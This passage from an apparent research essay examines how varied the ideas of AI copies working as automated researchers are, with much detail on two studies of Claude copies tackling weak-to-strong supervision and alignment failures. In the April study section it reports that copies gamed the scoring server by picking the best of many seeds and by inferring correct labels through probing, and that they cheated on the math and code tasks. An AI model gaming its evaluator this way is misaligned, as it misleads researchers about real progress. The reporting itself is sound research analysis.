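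Most of these preferences existed before fine-tuning. Parikh compared the probabilities each base model gave to the most popular answers in the whole census. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo choose that favourite more consistently.

Later training doesn't have to narrow a model this much. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 have the same base model, yet the first repeats itself far more than the second. A laboratory that trains its own model could choose a training method that preserves variety. It would also have to consider how much the copies reason before answering, because 22 of 25 models that let users turn off reasoning gave more conventional answers with it on, and automated researchers will probably reason a lot.

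### Two proofs on the same day

Researchers who use the same model can also end up doing the same work. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a case in quantum cryptography. The problem was about unclonable encryption, which aims to stop someone who intercepts a message from splitting it into two versions that can both be read once the key is known.

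Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a proof that an efficient form of this encryption exists without extra assumptions. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at different University of California campuses, had submitted a proof of the same result three hours and 18 minutes earlier. Both teams had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and credited it with the core ideas. Ragavan let it work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a custom system that helps models propose and criticize solutions.

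Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute, the Simons Institute in Berkeley, earlier that month, which explains why both teams chose the problem and started at about the same time. The shared model may explain why both solved it so quickly, but proofs of the same result can use different arguments, and human teams also race each other to prove one. Neither paper had been peer reviewed.

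The first construction that Ananth and Sahai's system proposed was essentially one that other cryptographers had published earlier that year. The new part was a proof that the construction was more secure than anyone had shown. If a model's first idea comes from the literature, another copy is likely to find the same idea there. For a laboratory, the main drawback would be duplicated work, which a shared memory could reduce.

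### Coding agents that vary their methods

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found much more variety in a different kind of task. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already studied this question with the same data. An analyst must choose which policies to examine, how to measure immigration, which countries to include and which statistical model to use. Each combination of choices is a specification.

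Claude Code estimated an average of 53 specifications per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. The findings were still consistent, with most estimates in all three groups statistically indistinguishable from no effect (59% for the human teams, 77% for Claude Code and 61% for Codex).

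A group of runs can cover less than its number of specifications suggests, because different runs may try the same ones. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and logistic regression in none, while Claude Code used each in 70%. Both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction on a combined measure of support for social policy, probably because they built it from a more uniform set of survey questions.

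Still, this is evidence against the view that copies always do the same thing. Data analysis has a familiar set of options that a model can work through if it knows them. The models in the hypothesis test may have looked more repetitive because there is no such set for coming up with a new hypothesis. The consistent findings are reassuring only if the runs don't share errors.

### When the copies discuss their ideas

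The separate runs in all these cases couldn't read one another's ideas, but Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of agents that could. Most of the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-V3. Each group discussed one of 20 research topics and produced a single research proposal. They ran 50 separate discussions per topic for each kind of group, measured how varied the resulting proposals were with one embedding model, and repeated the measurement with a second.

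| Group | Members | Vendi score | Vendi score, second embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Early-career researchers of equal rank | 8.08 | 5.85 |
| Leader-led | A senior expert who directs junior members | 6.93 | 5.10 |
| Vertical | A mix of senior, mid-career and early-career researchers | 6.08 | 4.13 |
| Naive | Agents without roles | 5.57 | 4.14 |
| Interdisciplinary | Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 3.62 |

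The second embedding model gives much lower scores but almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

Groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, even less varied than those of agents without roles. In neuroscience, the groups kept combining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses in their titles. This may be because every group had a similar mix of experts and looked for what their fields had in common, so the groups resembled each other even though their members differed.

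Chen and colleagues describe leader-led groups as collapsing too, because members followed the leader. Members opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of these sessions and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. But the proposals from leader-led groups were the second most varied of the five. This may be because members deferred to their own leader while different groups' leaders set different directions.

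Seniority alone doesn't explain the results either, because when all members had equal standing, groups with senior personas were more varied than groups with junior ones. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the lower variety to expertise combined with hierarchy. The more varied horizontal groups produced proposals that scored lower for overall quality than the interdisciplinary ones (7.88 out of 10 against 8.50), though they scored highest for workability. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself, so the quality scores are less trustworthy than the diversity scores, which agreed with human experts in 87% of comparisons.

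Increasing group size from three members to seven barely increased the variety of proposals. The Vendi score divided by the number of members fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues interpret the fall in the per-member score as diminishing returns, but each discussion produced one proposal however many agents took part, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to group size.

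Discussions started with the most varied ideas when every agent wrote down its own before seeing anyone else's. When agents talked in small subgroups that changed each round, variety rose again partway through, and the agents kept criticizing one another for longer. This agrees with the earlier simulations, in which partly isolated subgroups and delayed sharing kept a group from settling too soon.

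Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse comes mainly from the structure of the interaction, not the model. Their results with other models make this less certain. GPT-5.1 agents tended to stay in the same narrow range of ideas under every structure they tried. With OpenAI's o1-mini, splitting agents into subgroups seemed to reduce variety, although the agents' personas also differed between those conditions. A better structure can preserve the variety a model already has, but it may not add much.

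### Ways to get more variety

**Temperature** controls how strongly the software favours the most likely next piece of text. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. The lopsided prior in the earlier example puts 70% on one approach family and 3% on each of ten others. If a copy chose its family in a single step, a temperature of 2 would cut the most likely family's share to about 33%, and nine copies would cover about 5.6 families instead of 3.4. But raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of every word, so high temperatures tend to make the text incoherent.

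Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which keeps the text coherent by excluding any continuation much less likely than the top one. Still, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p did not increase diversity in the tests its inventors ran with people, so its failure here is weak evidence about other methods. Users may also be unable to change the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models showed no change in how much their answers varied, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

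**Mixing models** helped a little in the hypothesis test, and Parikh's results suggest why it didn't help more. When models avoid the most common answer, they mostly choose the same second one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Less heavily trained models vary more, but their unusual answers are less reliable. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the most unusual answers, but only 15 of a sample of 22 that no other model gave were valid. When Chen and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 within groups, the ranking of group structures stayed the same.

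**Asking for originality.** Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. The strongest, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify, but the share that it couldn't classify roughly doubled. The rewording probably changed the language more than the ideas.

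Giving every copy the same instruction can also lead many of them to the same new answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named twelve kinds, compared with four when asked simply for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian.

Giving each copy a different prompt looks more promising. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents the viewpoint of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions stayed about the same. The prompt must not ask for a particular result, however. When the agents were told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, though the estimates barely changed.

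Xu and colleagues generated research directions for 95 real AI researchers and measured how similar each direction was to its closest match among the others. The average similarity was 0.704 when the system used brief descriptions of the researchers. It fell to 0.663 when the system used detailed profiles of each person's past work, tools and open problems, and chose the best-fitting of several candidate directions. Also penalizing candidates that resembled directions already chosen for other researchers lowered it to 0.608, and the directions still suited the researchers almost as well.

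Suppose the system scores each candidate by its fit minus a penalty of 0.2 times its similarity to an idea already chosen. A candidate with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62, while one with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.65, so the system chooses the second. A laboratory could use the same rule on copies by having each propose several ideas before any starts work. It could also assign the research directions itself, which takes less effort but requires someone to know in advance which directions are worth trying.

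## Nine copies of Claude on one alignment problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published a test of a low-effort way to assign directions, which is to give each copy a short, vague suggestion and let it work out the rest. They ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as automated researchers on one problem, once with a different direction for each copy and once with no directions. They compared how well the two teams did and how varied their ideas were.

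### Weak-to-strong supervision

People who train an AI more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback, because they can't always tell which of its answers are right. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this problem on a small scale. A weak model, the teacher, stands in for the people and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. Researchers then look for a way to train a stronger model, the student, on those labels so that it does better than its teacher. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot responses. Both models were small, and a training run took less than two hours, so the copies could test many methods.

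Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23, while one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. If the student ends up worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

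The accuracies in this example are invented, but the PGRs of 0.23 and 0.97 are the experiment's main results. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine copies with directions then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total, about 89 each, and cost roughly $18,000.

### How the copies worked

Each copy worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the others. It could post findings to a forum that all nine read, and upload its code for the others to use. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR when a copy submitted its predictions.

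The copies chose what order to work in. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had prescribed a fixed sequence (propose ideas, plan, write code, run the full training, analyze the results), and the copies did worse. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, a copy following the sequence went on to a full training run anyway. Without the sequence, copies tested the assumption with a small experiment first.

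The comparison with the two researchers favors the copies. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the copies could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the copies' total. The result shows that a laboratory can buy a lot of progress on this kind of problem for $18,000, but it doesn't show that a copy makes more progress per hour than a human researcher.

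The 0.97 is probably also too high. The copies could submit predictions without limit, so they could choose methods by their test scores. Some trained the same method many times with different random seeds (numbers that determine chance details such as the order of the examples) and kept the best run. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.60 and chance typically moves a run up or down by 0.05. The best of 100 runs would score about 0.73 on average. Copies also worked out some correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

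Still, much of the improvement seems real, because the best method also worked on tasks the copies had not used to develop it. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method reached 0.94 at judging answers to math problems and 0.47 at judging computer code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied on what the student could already do without training, which was much less for code.

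Wen and colleagues also tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the untrained student's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels. On the production data those preferences were too weak to help, and the result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a test of the copies' best method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one. Nobody has reported whether the best method, which had a PGR of 0.97, would work at that scale.

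### With and without directions

The directions were short. According to Anthropic's summary, one copy was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to think about giving some training examples more weight than others. Clark (2026) quotes a third direction in *Import AI 454*: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out a model's existing knowledge without using labels.

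The team without directions improved more slowly and reached a lower final PGR. Anthropic puts it at almost triple the human baseline, so it was a little under 0.69. Nine copies without directions therefore did far better than the tuned older methods, and directions added roughly another 0.3.

To see how widely the ideas spread, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven approach families:

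- self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions
- ensembles, which combine several models
- distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
- data filtering
- confidence weighting
- changes to the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes
- unsupervised elicitation
- curricula, which put the training examples in a deliberate order
- methods that use the model's internals
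- evolutionary methods
- other

They then computed the idea entropy across the copies at each step. If six of the nine copies work on self-training, two on distillation and one on an ensemble, the entropy is 1.22 bits out of a maximum of 3.17, equivalent to an even split across about 2.3 families.

The copies without directions soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, while those with directions stayed spread out. Wen and colleagues call this convergence "entropy collapse".

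Entropy can also fall as copies finish, because its maximum depends on how many are still working. With five left, the maximum is 2.32 bits. Wen and colleagues left out the late steps with fewer than five copies still working. The drop from nine copies to five can still lower entropy, but it can't explain a collapse that happened early.

A team can have low entropy at each step and still try several families of methods overall. If all nine copies try self-training on Monday and distillation on Tuesday, the entropy is 0 on both days, but the team has tried two families. This is still slow, because the nine copies test only one family at a time.

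### Why the copies crowded together

The copies without directions had the same prior, but they also read the same forum, where one copy's early success could have attracted the others. Both teams had the forum, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. A team with neither directions nor a forum would have helped separate the two effects.

One of the earlier trials suggests that the prior alone can cause crowding. Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas before there were any results to imitate. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training and a few other directions. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it.

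Copies that worked from these ready-made ideas also made much less progress. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the copies kept spending computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else. This is a reason to keep directions vague. A copy told only to look at the model's internals can drop a failing idea and still do something different from the others.

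*Athanor* (2026) describes similar crowding in a team of four agents improving a model through further training. Within the first hour, each agent chose the same public dataset as its largest source of examples. None ran a controlled comparison with another dataset, and together they looked at only 43 of the 447 available. The team later tried to diversify and failed. These agents could read one another's files from the start, so here too it is hard to tell how much of the crowding came from the prior and how much from the sharing.

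### How much luck could explain

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) notes that Wen and colleagues' comparison changes only whether the copies are given starting directions and keeps the model, scoring and budget the same. That makes the comparison clean, but it included only one team of each kind. If directions made no difference, the team that had them would still finish ahead half the time.

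Runs that start identically can end with very different results. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight times on the same programming problem, and the final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. The gaps persisted even after much more computing. Each run tended to stay in one region of possible solutions, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin, and to keep refining what it found there.

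A team's result should vary less than a single agent's because it depends on the best of several attempts. In the same study, the standard deviation on that problem was 13.3 for single runs and 8.6 for the best of four shorter, independent runs. But if copies share a forum, one lucky discovery can set the whole team's course, which could make results vary more from team to team.

A gap of 0.3 is less likely to be luck than a gap of 0.03, but how unlikely depends on how much identical teams vary. Suppose their final PGR has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two such teams then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a gap of 0.28 would be unusual. If the standard deviation for teams were 0.2 instead, the same gap would be unremarkable. Nobody has measured this variation, and running a few more teams of each kind would settle the question. The experiment's 90% confidence intervals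 for the entropy come from resampling the copies within each team, so they don't show how much a new team would differ.

The closest independent comparison found a similar result. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, teams of ten agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, with 200 experiments per team. A team whose agents had different specialties, such as the model's architecture or its optimizer, improved the score by 0.73%. A team whose agents had identical prompts improved it by 0.60%, and a single agent that ran all 200 experiments improved it by 0.52%.

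This study also had only one run of each kind. If assigned differences had no effect, the runs with them would still come out ahead in both studies a quarter of the time by chance. The effect may also depend on the problem, since *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports no benefit from giving five copies different human-written directions.

Wen and colleagues did not run a single copy for 800 hours, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the progress came from using nine. The study with specialists did compare one agent with ten that had identical prompts. Given the same number of experiments, the ten gained only slightly more, but they ran 16.8 experiments an hour instead of 2.3 and finished in about 12 hours instead of 88.

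### What the directions supplied

If the difference between the teams is real, the directions may have helped by spreading the copies out, but they may also have contained good advice. For example, one direction was to use interpretability tools, and a method that scored 0.93 begins by examining the student's internal workings. If such hints were the main benefit, giving all nine copies the best direction might have worked as well as giving them nine different ones, but Wen and colleagues did not try this.

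They do report that copies succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail, so they were not simply handing out answers they already knew. They suggest that an automated researcher may need diversity more than taste, meaning a sense of which ideas will work. But Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that people supplied the diversity in this experiment. He sees the main open question as whether AI systems can propose their own directions.

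The skewed pool consisted of specific ideas, and the reported results don't show whether Claude could write a good list of vague directions. If it can, a laboratory might need only to ask one copy for nine directions that differ as much as possible and give one to each copy. That copy would see the whole list as it wrote, so it could avoid repeats, which nine copies choosing separately can't do.

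Another weakness of the entropy figures is that Claude sorted the ideas into families, and many methods fit more than one. The method that scored 0.93 looks for a pattern inside the student that separates better responses from worse ones. It gives more weight to examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher, adjusts the student by an evolutionary search, and combines sixteen trained versions. It could be classed as a model-internals, confidence-weighting, evolutionary or ensemble method.

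A copy told to work on confidence weighting would probably describe such a method as confidence weighting, and Claude might sort it under that label. This could make the methods of the copies with directions look more varied than they were. Cai and colleagues reduced a similar problem by having a language model rewrite every program as a description in a standard format before comparing them. People could also sort a sample of the ideas without knowing which team each came from, which would avoid having one model family check its own work. The PGR scores don't depend on the sorting, so the team with directions did better whatever the true entropy was.

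Both teams worked only on the chat task. Wen and colleagues chose it because the copies had found ways to cheat on the other two. On math, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and on code, a copy could run a program to see whether it worked. The later tests show that some methods transfer to math and code, but not that directions would help on those tasks. On a problem where self-training is the best approach, directions could lead eight of the nine copies to try something worse.

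### Three ways to share findings

Wen and colleagues also tried three ways of sharing findings. In one, the copies searched a database by keyword. In another, they had a more flexible search tool on a remote server but still typed keyword-like queries. The third method, which worked best, put every finding in each copy's sandbox as files it could browse. By browsing, a copy may come across a useful result that it wouldn't have thought to search for.

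This supports part of the case for copies, since few human teams could read everything their colleagues write. In the study with specialist agents, sharing results mattered more than specializing. A team without the shared record of earlier experiments improved the score by only 0.33%.

The simulations of human groups suggest that complete sharing should make copies converge. Wen and colleagues don't report how the three methods affected idea entropy, so it is unknown how much diversity was lost. But the copies given different starting directions all used the same forum and still didn't converge. Different starting directions may let a team share everything and keep its ideas diverse, at least for five days. Wen and colleagues based these findings on development runs and did not confirm them at full scale.

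### The copies' judgment or evolutionary search

A laboratory could instead maintain diversity with an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of methods, scores them and makes new ones by changing or combining those it selects. The search can give more chances to neglected approaches. Akhbari describes how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, keeps the best program of each of many types, so an unusual program can stay in the pool even if a conventional one scores higher.

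Wen and colleagues prefer to let the copies decide what to try next, because evolutionary search uses only the score. If a promising method gets a negative PGR because its training became unstable, the search might abandon the whole approach. A copy could read the training logs, correct a setting and run the method again. They also expect the copies' judgment to improve as models improve, whereas a fixed search rule won't.

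However, a laboratory can combine the two. Akhbari describes another evolutionary system, AIRA₂, whose agents read their own logs and run several experiments before they submit a method. The search then selects from methods that the agents have already had a chance to repair.

Cai and colleagues tested a simpler combination. At fixed points, their system starts four new branches from an agent's current files, clears the conversation history in each, lets all four work for a while and continues with the highest-scoring one. On a scale where 0 is the worst result and 1 the best, the system averaged 0.71 over eleven tasks, compared with 0.45 for an uninterrupted run with the same budget. Clearing the history alone gave 0.55, and branching alone gave 0.57.

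The gain from clearing the history suggests that an agent's earlier reasoning helps keep it in one idea basin. Clearing the history might also help copies on a team, but Cai and colleagues' agents had no forum. With a forum, a copy with a cleared history may go straight back to self-training after reading the other eight copies' posts about it.

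## Teams of five copies on ten alignment failures

The April comparison had only one team of each kind, so luck could explain its result. Two of the researchers behind it then worked on a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, which are kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure, that developers want to train out of a model. The study ran a similar comparison, with seven runs for each kind of team, and found no benefit from different starting ideas.

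The study seems to be a later version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Its lead author is not the Chen who led the study of agents' group discussions.

### How each team worked

Each failure had its own team, which trained one small model with roughly two to seven billion weights. One team tried to reduce sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Another worked on power seeking, in which a model takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage. A third worked on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests that a model should refuse.

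A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes, similar to the PGR in the April study. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on them. A method that closes 40%, 20% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores the cube root of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 20%.

A method must improve every benchmark to score above 0 overall. This may discourage unfamiliar approaches, because a new method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third ranks no higher than one that does nothing. But the copies also saw the result on each benchmark, so they could notice a promising method despite its score of 0.

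Before a team started, four other Claude agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for reproducing each method they found. Each copy then repeated the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the team's leaderboard, search the web and rank a few candidate methods.
2. Write up the best candidate as a short paper without results.
3. After an automated monitor approves the code, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
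4. Receive a score and post it to the team's forum with the code.

The copy began each attempt in a fresh session and relied on a file listing what it had already tried. It continued until its results stopped improving, for at most 48 hours.

The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods. Each team's best method closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who covered seven of the failures and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each team's best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts.

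### One training method for each failure

Most teams used one type of training almost exclusively:

| Failure | Most common type of training | Share of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Preference optimization | 100% |
| Sycophancy | Self-distillation | 98% |
| Privacy violation | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% |
| Power seeking | Preference optimization | 95% |
| Prompt injection | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% |
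| Deception | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% |
| Hallucination | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% |
| Social bias | Preference optimization | 61% |
| Jailbreaks | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference optimization trains it on comparisons between answers. Self-distillation trains it on its own behaviour under better conditions, which in the sycophancy runs meant its answers when it wasn't giving in to the user.

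Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. The sycophancy methods, for example, followed a 2023 paper that reduced sycophancy with simple synthetic data. The table partly supports this, since copies with a single favourite technique would have used it for every failure. But it can't show whether the copies' preferences came from the survey or from training.

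The copies may also have chosen these techniques because they worked. When Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with only supervised fine-tuning allowed, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap if the copies could create their own training data and 6.0% if they had to use public data. When the copies could create their own data and also use one form of self-distillation, the best method closed 18.7%. The unrestricted team closed 26.4%. So assigning some copies to supervised fine-tuning would probably have wasted their time. These were single runs, and none tested preference optimization on its own.

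The teams working on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty also switched methods around the middle of the run, moving from mostly supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once it did better. The rules allowed only one chip and half an hour per method, which made reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) hardly practical. Only two of the 1,601 methods used it.

How uniform the teams look also depends on how their methods are categorized. The table uses five broad types of training, but Chen and colleagues measured diversity with seven to ten approach families for each failure, taken from the literature on that failure. By that measure, the average entropy was about half of its maximum. With eight families, this is 1.5 bits, the entropy of an even split across about three families. The reward hacking team kept exploring different families to the end of its run, even though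 all its methods used preference optimization.

People who read the same literature can also reach the same idea. On deception, the best human proposal and the copies' best method both trained the model to give the answer it gives when nobody is pressuring it. Overall, though, the human ideas were somewhat more surprising. Three Claude models rated how surprising each idea was, given earlier research, from 1 to 100. The human ideas averaged 42, and a matched sample of the copies' ideas averaged 33.

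### Starting with five human ideas, one or none

Chen and colleagues first compared two groups of 30 runs across seven failures. In one group, each run started from a human idea, and in the other, each run chose its own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. But each run started from just one idea, so the comparison couldn't show whether a team benefits when its members start from different ideas.

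They tested that on jailbreaks, with three kinds of team and seven runs of each. In the first kind, the copies received no human ideas. In the second, all five copies received the same idea, which changed from run to run. In the third, each copy received a different idea, drawn at random from the seven that people had proposed for jailbreaks. Every copy that received an idea got it as a full written proposal, with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve it, and switch to something else if another approach clearly won after a fair trial.

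To track the teams' diversity, Chen and colleagues had Claude sort the methods into eight families and computed the idea entropy of eleven consecutive methods at a time. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams that shared one idea started at 1.5. Five copies in five different families would have had 2.3 bits, so even the teams with different ideas had some overlap from the start.

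The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four attempts per copy. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits out of a maximum of 3. At that level, about ten of every eleven methods belong to the same family.

The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score. However, the three averages stayed within one another's confidence intervals throughout, so this doesn't show that human ideas lowered scores.

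The ideas were also weak starting points. The best of the seven closed about 10% of the gap on jailbreaks, while the copies' best method in the main experiment closed 67%. A copy that started from one of these ideas soon had good reason to drop it and could see better methods on the leaderboard.

The teams differed in diversity for only about the first 20 of some 150 methods, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the value of diversity than it first seems. Different starting ideas weren't enough to keep these teams diverse, and a team that stayed diverse for the whole run might still have done better.

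### Most of the gains came early

In the ten main runs, the teams reached about 80% of their final scores in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues call this the exploratory phase and conclude that it was the productive part. But diversity fell only slightly on average, so the early part of a run wasn't much more exploratory than the rest.

Even a search that learns nothing makes most of its gains early. Suppose that 160 methods get random scores from a bell curve centred on 0. On average, the best of the first 40 will score about 81% as high as the best of all 160, because records become harder to break. The timing of the gains therefore doesn't show that early diversity caused them.

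Chen and colleagues also report that breadth of exploration didn't correlate with performance, because diversity stayed roughly flat while scores improved. This is weak evidence that diversity doesn't help, for a similar reason. The best score so far can never fall, so it will rise whether diversity matters or not. Comparing repeated runs on the same failure, starting with the 21 jailbreak runs, would be more informative because it could show whether the more varied teams finished with better scores.

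One of two longer runs also levelled off early. In each, twelve copies spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a much larger model. On a 32-billion-weight model, the best accepted score was still rising on the last day. On a 72-billion-weight model, the best accepted method came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions replaced it. Those 960 copy-hours without progress could be a sign of premature convergence. But twelve submissions scored higher and were rejected because they failed a check that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests, so the copies may have run into a real trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues don't report the diversity of these runs.

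### Requiring novel methods

A laboratory can also push copies away from their usual ideas by rejecting predictable ones. Chen and colleagues tried this on sycophancy and power seeking. A copy could train a method only if a Claude judge with web access rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. After a rejection, the copy could propose another method.

| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
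|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Share of the gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The filter rules out the obvious methods, so it almost guarantees higher surprise ratings. It did not visibly lower the benchmark scores, which is the more interesting result.

Chen and colleagues tested the winning methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI holds long conversations with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. On power seeking, the method from the filtered search was much safer than the one from the ordinary search. On sycophancy, the filtered search's method had the higher benchmark score but was less safe in the Petri test, and only slightly better than no training. An unusual method may fit the benchmarks in a way that doesn't carry over to other situations.

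The filter may not make a team more diverse, because it compares each method with published research, not with the other copies' methods. All five copies could still settle on the same unusual idea. To get them to try different methods, the judge would also have to penalize methods that resemble a teammate's.

### What the forum was worth

To measure the value of sharing, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the setup removed and compared the best results after 150 methods:

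| Forum and leaderboard | Literature survey | Internet | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 29.4% |

Taken at face value, removing the forum and leaderboard lowered the team's score by about a quarter. This fits the earlier study of specialist agents, in which a team without a shared record of experiments did much worse. It also supports the claim that copies benefit from reading one another's results.

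Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of one setup differ by more than the gaps between setups. The best result came from a team without internet access. Luck seems the most likely explanation, unless web searches distracted the other teams. The filtered sycophancy run scored 11 percentage points higher than the ordinary one, which could also be luck.

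The run without a forum could also help answer a question the April study left open. If the five copies in that run crowded into one family without seeing one another's results, their shared prior and the survey would be enough to explain the crowding. If they stayed spread out, the forum would be the more likely cause. Chen and colleagues don't report that run's entropy, but they could calculate it from the methods the run produced.

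### Why the two studies disagree

In April, nine copies with different directions stayed diverse and reached a PGR about 0.3 higher than nine copies without them. In August, five copies that started with different ideas soon lost that diversity and did not benefit from it. At least four explanations are possible.

Luck may explain much of the April gap, but it probably didn't mask an equally large benefit in August. If the scores of identical teams have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two averages of seven teams has a standard deviation of 8 points. A benefit of 30 points would then have been obvious in August, though one of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

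For most of the ten failures, the literature already contained techniques that worked well after some refinement. On sycophancy, the popular choice was far better than supervised fine-tuning. In April, by contrast, the best of the tuned older methods had recovered only 0.23 of the gap, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches. This matches the simulated landscapes, where exploring helps only if the first peak a group finds is a poor one.

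All the August teams read a literature survey of their alignment failure before proposing anything, so copies with different starting ideas had the same list of alternatives and could move to the same one when their own idea failed. Chen and colleagues caution that their comparison can't show whether human ideas help, because every team read published human research. The April copies had some background material and code for older methods, but Wen and colleagues don't describe a survey like this one. A survey could also widen a team's search by listing methods that copies would otherwise overlook, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

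**Vague directions and specific ideas.** The April directions were deliberately vague, while the August copies received complete proposals. Once a copy had ruled out its proposal, nothing kept it working in that area, whereas a vague direction might have. Specific ideas had also done worse than vague directions in the April development runs, but Claude had written those ideas.

This last explanation best accounts for the loss of diversity, and the availability of good known methods probably best accounts for the unguided teams' strong scores. Both could be true. The fresh sessions may also have contributed, because each copy read the leaderboard before every new attempt and so had regular chances to switch to the leading approach. The model was also newer, and the August teams had only five copies.

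### Experiments that could settle it

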